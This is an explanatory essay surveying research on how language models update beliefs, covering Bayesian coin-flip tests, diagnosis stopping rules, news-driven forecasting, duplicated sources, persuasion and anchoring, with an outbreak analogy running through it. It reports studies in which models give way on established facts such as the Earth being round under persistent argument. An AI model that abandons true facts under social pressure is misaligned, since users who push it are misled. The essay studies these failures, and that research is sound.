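A model that updates correctly can still be wrong for a long time if its initial expectation, or prior, is poor. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often had biased priors, so their first predictions were inaccurate. With enough flips in the context, their predictions changed broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to poor priors and secondarily to faulty updating.

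Suppose a model starts with an expectation equivalent to having seen 14 heads in 20 flips, and the coin is actually fair. After 20 new flips with 10 heads, it should put the chance of heads at 24/40, or 60%. After a total of 180 new flips with 90 heads, the estimate should be 104/200, or 52%. Someone who checked after the first 20 new flips might call the model anchored, even though every update was correct.

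An outbreak is harder to judge than a coin for two reasons. Someone may have to decide whom to isolate after only three reports, so "enough data" may come too late to help. The right explanation for an outbreak may also be missing from those the model considers at the start, whereas a coin's chance of heads always lies between 0 and 1, so the model can consider every possible answer from the beginning.

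### Sixteen pieces of scientific evidence

Real evidence is messier than coin flips, and some of it is irrelevant. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested models on published biological data about the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and traits. A typical hypothesis is that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model estimates the probability that a direct test, which it can't see, supports the hypothesis.

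For 256 episodes in each domain, Igoe and colleagues asked for this probability with no evidence, then with one piece, and so on up to sixteen. To separate updating from prior knowledge, they measured how far each model moved from its own starting belief:

$$w = \pm 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{odds after the evidence}}{\text{odds before any evidence}}$$

The sign is plus if the hypothesis is true and minus if it is false, so a positive value means movement towards the truth. Values are in decibans, and 10 decibans are a tenfold change in the odds.

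On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after refuting ones. By the sixteenth piece of evidence, Claude Opus 5 had moved least, by 1.39 decibans, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 58%. Qwen3 without reasoning had moved most, by 4.37 decibans, enough to raise it from 50% to 73%. Its probabilities were also the least accurate of any model's, so large movements are not a sign of good updating.

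The view has the weakest support in the cancer-gene domain. After sixteen pieces of evidence, neither frontier model (Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol) reliably gave the truth more probability than it had before seeing any evidence. A classifier that Igoe and colleagues had trained on such cases started near 50% and gained 18 percentage points, which shows that the evidence was informative.

Other results from the study suggest that the models may have been responding to the evidence, even though this looks like stubbornness. Across the three domains, the frontier models' individual updates were larger than the outcomes justified, though random variation in their answers exaggerates this somewhat. In a larger set of cancer-gene cases, both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones about 80% of the time, but the probabilities they stated were too low overall. Perhaps the evidence lowered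 their probabilities for true and false hypotheses alike, which would make them more accurate on the false ones, less accurate on the true ones, and about as accurate as before on average. If so, the models were reacting to the evidence but were bad at turning it into a probability, much like the forecasting models that could often tell which direction to move their forecasts after news but not how far.

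Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the first piece of evidence counts for more. They put one convincing result in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place among otherwise neutral results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the position made no detectable difference. Claude Opus 5 gave the result slightly less weight when it came first, by 0.27 decibans. Only the Qwen3 model and some versions trained from it gave the result more weight when it came first, and reasoning before answering reduced that effect by about 0.5 decibans. This is good evidence against a general tendency to overweight whatever comes first, and it agrees with the triage study, where shuffling the conversation did not reliably change the final scores. But the neutral results did not suggest a competing explanation that a model could stick to, and each question came in a fresh prompt that did not include the model's earlier probabilities.

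Models did worse when they had to choose the evidence. Igoe and colleagues hid the results of sixteen experiments and let each model pick one to reveal first. The best frontier model's choice removed 0.062 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice and 0.155 for a method that calculated the expected information from each experiment. A model may therefore respond sensibly to reports it is given but still search poorly for evidence, as in the interviews where the model asked mostly about the condition it had encountered first.

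The hypotheses in this study were all yes-or-no, which partly avoids the problem of missing answers, because "no" covers every way a hypothesis could be wrong. But the model never has to identify what is true instead. In an outbreak, knowing only that the disease isn't influenza isn't enough to decide how long people should isolate.

### Stopping too soon

A model that commits to an answer early may never receive the evidence that would have changed it. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, built from 1,050 published medical cases, that can distinguish stopping too early from failure to revise. The model receives ten possible diagnoses, then one finding at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding, it either waits or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case. Three other AI models marked the earliest finding at which the evidence rules out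 all but the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. On average, that point came after about 21 findings.

All nine models they tested often answered before it. The rate ranged from 16% of cases for Kimi-K2.5 to 99% for Qwen3-8B.

Feng and colleagues then returned to the cases where a model had made a wrong diagnosis early. They gave the same model all the findings up to the point of sufficient evidence, in a fresh context without its earlier answer. The correct diagnosis now had the highest probability in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. So for at least about half of the early errors, the model could identify the right diagnosis once it had the findings it lacked when it first answered. Someone who compared only the submitted diagnosis with the complete record might wrongly think the model had ignored those findings.

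In a second test, they reran every case that a model had answered too early, right or wrong, and blocked any diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy on these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 32.6% to 62.3%. The models lost a correct diagnosis in only 1.9% to 6.2% of cases.

These results imply different remedies for the two faults. If a model stops gathering evidence too soon, a user can ask again on day nine, or a developer can make it check more sources before answering. If a model keeps its first analogy despite new evidence, asking again with more evidence won't help much.

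But Feng and colleagues didn't test whether a model will take back a diagnosis it has already given. The first test left the earlier answer out of the new context, and the second removed each blocked diagnosis from the conversation. Both show that early findings usually don't keep a model on one diagnosis, but not whether its own early answer would. In the first test, between 22% and 51% of the diagnoses that were wrong early on also stayed wrong, and the result doesn't show whether those models lacked the medical knowledge or gave the early findings too much weight.

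Changing the order of the findings partly addresses that question. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the point of sufficient evidence, and the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of comparisons. But when a model waited until that point in both orders, its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly the same, with average differences of 0.009 to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Order seems to have mattered mostly by changing when models stopped, although these comparisons of probabilities exclude cases where a model stopped before it had sufficient evidence.

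Misleading early evidence had a more lasting effect. In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues inserted an early finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. The strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 percentage points more than the weak one. After all the real findings had arrived, 4 to 13 points of that difference remained, even though those findings were sufficient to rule out the wrong diagnosis. Of these experiments, this one is probably the most similar to a misleading first report about an outbreak, and it supports a weaker version of the view, that models largely, but not fully, follow the evidence.

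Neither reasoning nor greater capability reliably led models to answer at the right time. With reasoning switched on, seven models answered early in 94% to 99.7% of cases, and six of them became less accurate. Some stronger models waited too long instead. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave a diagnosis in 60% of cases, although the evidence eventually became sufficient in all of them.

The correct diagnosis was always among the ten options, so "sufficient evidence" means enough to exclude the other nine. Moving from influenza to SARS in the port city is the same kind of switch if the model is already considering both, and in that case the view that models follow the evidence is fairly convincing. The test doesn't show whether a model would suggest an eleventh diagnosis if the evidence excluded all ten, as it might with a new illness.

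### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two people can give the same probability but be very different in how much new evidence would change it. If both start out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, and one sees one head in two flips while the other sees 20 in 40, both should expect heads half the time. After one more head, the first should say 60% and the second about 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models keep track of this. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a record of 64 flips written out in order or a summary of how many were heads and tails. The two contain the same evidence about the coin, so an ideal observer would respond identically to any further flips. The researchers then added 16 new flips and estimated how much the old and new evidence each contributed to the answer:

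$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa \qquad w = 16 \times \frac{a}{S}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence, $\kappa$ is the share in the new flips, and $c$ is a constant. The weight $w$ is the number of new flips that would influence the model as much as the old evidence does. An ideal observer would count the old evidence four times as much as the new, so its $w$ is 64.

Models usually responded differently to new data after a record than after a summary, even when both had led to nearly the same estimate. Li and colleagues chose cases where the two estimates were within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 flips to both the record and the summary. They could make this comparison in six of the models. In four, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only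 Qwen3-32B responded the same way to the new flips in both cases, and it no longer did so when asked for the number of heads expected in 100 flips instead of the chance of heads on the next flip.

Across both questions, the nine models gave 64 flips the weight of between 20 and 53 flips when shown a record, and between 9 and 151 when shown a summary. A model is too easy to move if this weight is below 64 and too hard to move if it is above. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest, which counts against the claim that updating simply improves with scale. Imran and colleagues found better coherence in larger models, but they tested single pieces of evidence and did not measure how much earlier evidence an answer rested on.

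The wording of a question can also change which evidence a model seems to follow. Gupta and colleagues found that a record of flips outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B likewise followed the record and almost ignored a stated rate when it predicted the next flip as a continuation of the text, but it did the reverse when asked for an estimate.

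Reasoning largely solved the problem for coins. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips, whether they saw a summary or a record. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

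Outbreak reports are harder to add up than coin flips, because nobody knows how many flips a negative influenza test is worth as evidence. If a chatbot compresses a week of reports into the note "probably influenza-like", the note omits whether that judgment rests on two vague descriptions or two hundred examined patients. On day nine, the chatbot might hold too firmly to influenza or drop it at the first odd report, and a user couldn't infer from either reaction how it would have responded to the original reports.

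## The view that models change too easily, or for the wrong reasons

If a model switches its analogy from influenza to SARS on day nine, it may be following the evidence, or it may be reacting to a user who sounded annoyed or to the same wire story appearing on four websites. On the third view, models' poor ability to tell evidence apart from other text is a bigger problem than their slowness to revise.

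How often a model changes its answer is little evidence of whether it changes for the right reasons. A model that changed its answer at random 40% of the time would make 40% of the revisions it should make and 40% of those it shouldn't. Raising or lowering its overall rate of change would move both figures in the same direction. To raise the first without raising the second, the model has to better distinguish evidence that warrants a revision from evidence that doesn't.

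### When news makes forecasts worse

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports that news made the small models it tested less accurate at forecasting. The researchers took 500 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled and searched 17.4 million news articles, using only those collected in the 60 days before each forecast. The model rated the articles for relevance, summarised the most relevant and forecast five times, and the median was its answer.

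They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. The last column gives the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

| Model | Brier score | Average forecast | Correct ranking |
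|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 0.159 | 33% | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 0.250 | 49% | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with less news and a cautious prompt | 0.184 | 39% | 0.744 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 0.192 | 42% | 0.719 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 0.226 | 48% | 0.750 |

Only 15% of the events happened, so answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127 and beaten every row.

The models learned something from the news, since their rankings improved slightly, but their forecasts got worse because the news raised them overall. Qwen's average forecast was too high by 0.18 without news and by 0.34 with it. The square of that average error, which is one component of the Brier score, rose from 0.032 to 0.116. This accounts for about 0.083 of the Brier score's total rise of 0.091.

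The models seem to have treated coverage of a possibility as a sign that it would happen. Lu and Zhang checked this by adding five made-up articles per question that gave both sides equal weight. Balanced articles should have moved the average forecast very little, but it rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the Brier score got worse in all three setups that used news. One-sided articles moved forecasts by almost the same amount whether they carried the name of a major wire service (0.215) or an obscure site (0.212).

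The models in this study are small, and extra headlines didn't help the small EvolveCast models either. Outside material did help the newer models that Wang, Wang and Deng tested, so the result probably doesn't hold in this simple form for the best current systems. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models fixed on rumours or gave the latest items too much weight.

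### Three articles, one source

Lu and Zhang removed articles that shared a web address, but the same story often appears at many addresses. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were outside the sample. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

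Suppose that in the port city a news agency quotes one doctor who thinks the illness looks like SARS, and that such a story is three times as likely if the illness is like SARS as it is if the illness is influenza. Three newspapers print the story. Leaving aside the possibility of a new illness, the odds of SARS against influenza start at 0.25/0.70, or about 0.357. A reader can count the story once or three times:

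$$0.357 \times 3 = 1.07 \qquad\qquad 0.357 \times 3^3 = 9.64$$

The story, which comes from a single doctor, raises the probability of SARS from 26% to 52% when counted once and to 91% when counted three times.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that rely on the same wire report are slightly better evidence, because the second may have done some checking of its own, but they are still worse than two papers with their own reporters.

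Several reports from the same source can therefore provide more evidence than one report but less than the same number of independent reports. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence they provide when each report is right 65% of the time. If the correlation between the correctness of any two reports is 0.3, three agreeing reports count as 1.70 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6 they count as 1.27, and exact copies count as 1.

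To test whether models make this adjustment, Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge to check the claims against. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
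| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, even when they were given the note instructing them not to. But the number of copies wasn't the only factor, since both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and Llama accepted none when all three copies came from a single outlet.

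Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. If three reports are really one, its acceptance should have returned to the single-report figure of 0.64, but it fell to zero. This may be because the model had to answer true or false. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of single reports and for every claim with the note, which is much more consistent.

Newer models can do even better. When Shao and colleagues told models exactly how the reports depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight at every level of dependence. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, gave three exact copies nearly as much weight as three separate reports.

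Telling a model to count every source once isn't a safe fix. Opus and Sol followed that instruction, and their answers got worse when reports from the same source were independent. The rule works for reprints, but it discards information when one hospital sends three separate sets of test results. Shao and colleagues stated in the prompt how the reports depended on each other, but someone reading about an outbreak rarely knows this.

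### Persuasion and mere reading

A long conversation can also shift a model's answers when nobody has given it a new fact. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, then asked the question again. Some models spent ten rounds arguing with another model about moral dilemmas or whether to answer a risky request. Others read long political texts or researched political figures online, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything. These are the percentages of stated views that changed:

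| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Deliberate persuasion moved every model in both groups more than reading did, although the two groups answered different questions. Models also tend to disagree with one another on the persuasion questions, so their answers may have had more room to change.

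These moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, and a good argument can be a sound reason to change one's mind, so comparing methods of persuasion is more informative than counting changes of view. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its views when the other model supplied facts, and 64.4% when the other model said that high-status people held the opposite view. DeepSeek V3.1 changed slightly more of its views in response to the endorsements (42.2%) than to the facts (37.8%). A model that distinguished well between evidence and other text should respond to the facts more often than to the endorsements, and by a wider margin than GPT-5 did.

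Geng and colleagues tested which sentences changed the models' views during reading. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question, and the views still shifted. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information on the topic. But when Grok 4 read the conservative texts, its views shifted in 90% of cases with the full text, 90% with those 200 sentences blanked out, and 77% with only the ten most relevant sentences. Either the framing or a few relevant sentences therefore seems to be enough to shift a view.

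Models do better with single pieces of ordinary evidence. Suppose a model reads that the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, then learns of a water festival nearby. It should now think rain less likely. *Hearsay or Fact?* tested 15 model setups on updates like this, and all of them moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the move was smaller, as it should be, when the prompt introduced the new fact with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. But the hearsay wording also made models move in the wrong direction more often in the seven setups where the researchers checked for this.

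### Giving way without evidence

An ideal observer shouldn't change its beliefs much when a user offers no evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't verify anything for itself, and used its earlier concessions against it.

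All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Their eight successors, from February 2026, lasted longer. Some identified the appeals to friendship as manipulation and refused, but all eventually gave way to arguments about knowledge. A model would concede that its confidence only reflected patterns in its training data, then accept that it couldn't be sure about the Moon landings.

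The criterion for giving way was generous: suspending judgment counted, and a model needed to give way in only one of five runs to be counted as doing so at that turn. The results therefore show that models can be led to give way, but not how often this would happen with an ordinary user. The researchers also didn't try the same script on people, some of whom might say that the Earth is flat just to end the conversation.

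A model's day-one guess that an illness resembles influenza has far less evidence behind it than these well-established facts, so a user who simply insists that it resembles SARS would presumably need fewer than eight turns to change the model's answer.

A model can also give way when nobody is pushing. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, showed models an answer from an outside source such as a calculator, and compared the answers they then gave with those they gave unaided. Their results fit a simple formula:

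$$\text{final log-odds} = w \times \text{initial log-odds} + \text{weight of the outside answer}$$

Bayes' rule gives the initial view its full weight, $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured, so they gave their initial view too little weight, the opposite of anchoring. At $w = 0.4$, a model that began by favouring one answer by 9 to 1 would act as if it had favoured it by only 2.4 to 1.

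Checking the outside answer also did little to protect the models. On some logic problems, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it then adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes the same gap in professional material. Six models reliably detected made-up statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources, sometimes after flagging the problem in their own reasoning. A model may therefore explain why a report about the outbreak is unreliable and still rely on it.

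### Updates of the wrong size

In poker, each bet is evidence about the opponent's cards, and a researcher can calculate how strong that evidence is. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B during two-player games. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06. It seems to have changed its beliefs by about the same amount whether a bet revealed a lot or almost nothing.

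The model also put the probability that opponents held very weak hands at 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. This result comes from one older model in one game, and newer models may well do better. Even so, it is the clearest example of the pattern the third view describes, because the model's updates were large and almost unrelated to the evidence.

Other researchers tested overreaction with series of numbers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, repeated an experiment first run on people, in which each value depends partly on the one before:

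$$x_t = \mu + \rho\, x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant (zero in these tests), $\epsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\rho$ is the persistence, or how much of today's value carries over to tomorrow. If $\rho$ is 0 and today's value is 30, the best forecast for tomorrow is 0, because the 30 was only noise. Someone who behaves as if $\rho$ were 0.5 will forecast 15.

The models saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next two. They did this for five rounds, seeing one more value before each new forecast, with the whole conversation in their context. When forecasting the next value, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved as if they knew roughly how persistent the series was. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash treated noise as lasting change, overestimating persistence as people do. Their error was largest when the true persistence was low.

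The large models still made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead, and telling them more about how the series worked made their next-step forecasts worse. All of these models are old now, but the bias hasn't disappeared. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found that Qwen3-32B overreacted at every level of persistence they tried. With no persistence, the model's upward revisions overshot by an average of about 46% of their size.

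The equivalent in an outbreak would be a model abandoning its analogy to influenza because one hospital reported a strange cluster of cases that was actually a fluke. The comparison is loose, because forecasting a series of numbers involves no first analogy, and a model that overreacts to yesterday's figure might not overreact to a strange report about symptoms.

### Revising when nothing has changed

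*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, a set of reasoning problems that add a premise after the model could already have drawn a conclusion. In an invented example, a model reads that Ana is at work whenever the lab is open, and that the lab is open, so it concludes that Ana is at work. It should withdraw that conclusion if it then learns that Ana also needs a childminder to go to work, but not if it learns that the lab has a blue door. Most of the roughly 30 models tested were poor at revising, and those that revised well often did worse on problems where no revision was needed.

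We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how readily they changed, like the random model at the start of this section. It suggests that training a model to revise more could simply make it do so more often in both kinds of case.

Later work gives some reason to think the trade-off isn't fixed. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) made small edits to logic problems and measured separately how often models kept an outdated answer and how often they changed one that was still right. On the same 20 problems, Qwen3-4B kept outdated answers in 60% of the relevant cases and never changed a correct answer needlessly. Phi-4-mini kept outdated answers in 20% and changed correct ones needlessly in 10%, so it did 40 points better on the first measure and 10 points worse on the second. With so few problems, the 10% must be a single case.

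Dhanda's smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every edited problem, which avoids stubbornness but is hardly revision. Someone who checked only whether a model had dropped the influenza analogy would give this one a perfect score.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of edit. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time a new premise supported the conclusion, and wrong every time an edit removed the support or contradicted it. Dropping an analogy is closer to handling the edits it got wrong. The models were small and the problems very few, but the result is a reason not to treat "willingness to change" as one trait, since a model may accept new claims readily and still be bad at retracting old ones.

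### Does this contradict the view that models hold on?

Large updates and apparent stubbornness can come from the same fault. Suppose a model starts with even odds between influenza and SARS and reads eight reports. Six are vague, and each is 1.2 times as likely under influenza. Two are laboratory results, and each is 10 times as likely under SARS. An ideal observer ends up favouring SARS by about 33 to 1:

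$$\frac{10^2}{1.2^6} \approx 33$$

Now suppose the model shifts the odds in the right direction each time, but always by a factor of 3, however strong the report is. It ends up favouring influenza by $3^6/3^2$, or 81 to 1. It has reacted to all eight reports and overreacted to six of them, but anyone who saw only its final answer would conclude that it had stuck with influenza and ignored the laboratory.

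Something like this may have happened in the poker games. Although the model's updates were too large, its beliefs stayed closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the betting implied, which Ilanyan and Jain call "belief inertia". *Steering the Herd* (2025) describes a similar effect in simulated agents learning from one another whether a car was good. When the car was bad, their shared belief that it was good fell too slowly, because individual agents overreacted to the occasional good sign.

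How much a model updates isn't a stable trait either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examined the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that overreacted in poker, during repeated games of a different kind. Its updates were about the right size in early rounds and too small in later ones. Measuring internal beliefs instead of stated ones may explain part of the difference, but whether a model updates too little or too much depends on the task as well as the model.

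Poor discrimination can't explain all the evidence for the first view. In the CLIMB interviews, the model favoured whichever condition came up first, and being swayed by any text wouldn't explain that preference. The forecasters in the number experiments instead gave too much weight to the newest value. The interviewing model chose its own questions, while the forecasters received each new value regardless of what they had predicted. If this difference explains the results, a chatbot that runs its own searches about the port city could keep the influenza analogy for too long, but drop it too early when a user pastes in the day's headlines.

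## Whether an analogy holds a model as a number does

Most research on anchoring, in people and in language models, uses numbers. The results seem to support the view that models keep their first interpretation, but they may not extend to analogies, such as comparing a new outbreak to influenza. A model that is easily swayed by numbers might still be good at dropping a poor comparison.

### The wheel of fortune

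In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the experiment that made anchoring famous. A wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number. They then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index:

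$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

For the wheel, this is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. If people's answers blend the anchor with their own guess, the index is the weight they give to the anchor. Here they would have put 36% of the weight on the wheel and 64% on their own guess of about 34%. The right weight for the wheel is zero, because it has nothing to do with the United Nations.

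Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, reran the experiment on six small open models and added variants about Asian or French-speaking countries. The variants matter because a model may have read about the original in training. Most estimates moved towards the anchor, but the size of the shift differed a lot between models.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested larger models too. They used 60 questions with a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, followed by a request for the number. Another 40 questions came after an irrelevant statement, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the effect was statistically reliable and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the usual human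 range of 0.4 to 0.6. For irrelevant numbers, the answer had to change by more than 20% on average. These are the results for six of their eleven models:

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
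| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

The slot machine had little effect on the stronger models, but a number in the question itself still anchored them about a third of the time. This suggests that analogies may anchor them too, since an analogy is always about the matter in question. The comparison between the two columns is rough because the questions and thresholds differ. A number in a question can also be a real clue, since people don't usually ask whether a country has more than 2,500 fjords if it has only a few. And the index doesn't account for the direction of the shift, so random variation in a model's answers makes the model look more anchored than it is.

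### Anchoring when a model doesn't know

A first analogy usually rests on some evidence, so an experiment that compares useful numbers with useless ones is more relevant than the one with the wheel. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 50 factual questions, along with a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source.

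GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices when the number was random. Qwen3-8B, which did not reason first, had an index of about 0.95, so its answers moved almost as far as the random numbers did. Asking it for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered its index to 0.34, but the same request raised gpt-oss-120b's index from 0.04 to 0.20.

The low figure for GPT-6.1 Sol isn't very reassuring, because the model already knew many of the answers and so could ignore the anchors. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of exactly zero on facts it knew, but when it was asked about invented commodities, which it could know nothing about, the anchor almost completely determined its answers.

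Bose points out that this could be a rational use of the only information available. Suppose a model has its own uncertain estimate, with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and an independent number from a source, with variance $\sigma_s^2$. If the errors are normally distributed, the best weight to give the source is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

If the model has almost no prior information, $\sigma_m^2$ is very large and $w$ is close to 1. This is true of a new illness on day one, as it is of an invented commodity, so it is not a mistake for the model to rely heavily on the first description.

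A model would be wrong to keep giving the first description the same weight as more reports arrive. Once there are nine equally reliable and independent reports, the first should get about a ninth of the weight. Standard anchoring experiments can't show whether a model would make this adjustment, because they end once the model has been given a number and made an estimate. They measure how strongly a number influences an answer at one moment, whereas the question about analogies is how long the influence lasts.

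Uncertainty also seems to matter for strong models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered estimation questions tied to a bet about a donation, each with a threshold. Even at a high reasoning setting, its answers were usually much higher when the threshold was high. The thresholds lay in a range where an answer on either side was easy to justify. This agrees with Owusu and Feldman (2026), cited in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), who found that susceptibility to anchors is related to a model's confidence and post-training.

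It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models, but those were also among the largest. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much models deliberated and found that no amount reduced anchoring. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the average anchoring score across five questions by only 0.015, not quite enough to rule out chance. Anchoring was the only bias in that study on which the models erred in the same direction as people.

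Models also anchor outside quizzes. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models acting as sellers to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and the tactic influenced other models much as it influences people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave work lower scores when they saw information about an earlier score. The prompt containing that information also differed in other ways, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole drop.

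### Would an analogy work the same way?

Whether an analogy anchors a model as a number does depends on how anchoring works, which is still disputed even for people. The traditional explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. If so, there is little reason to expect the same effect from analogies, because influenza and SARS are not points on a scale that someone could adjust along. But in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction like this.

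Another explanation is selective accessibility. When people consider whether 65% could be right, they think of facts that would make it right, and those facts stay in mind when they give an estimate. An analogy should then have a stronger effect than a number, because "influenza" brings far more to mind than "65%". Huang and colleagues suggest that this explanation may partly apply to language models too.

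*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) links numerical anchoring to pathways between a model's components, which explained the effect better than individual components did. The study only used numbers, but if a misleading analogy affected answers through the same pathways, that would be good evidence that the two effects are related.

The argument that a model will hold on to an analogy more firmly than a number has four steps:

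1. An analogy supplies a connected set of expectations, including causes and a sense of which facts matter.
2. The model applies those expectations even where the new case is different.
3. The expectations change what the model looks for and how it interprets what it finds.
4. The model therefore fails to notice, or notices late, that the likeness is only superficial.

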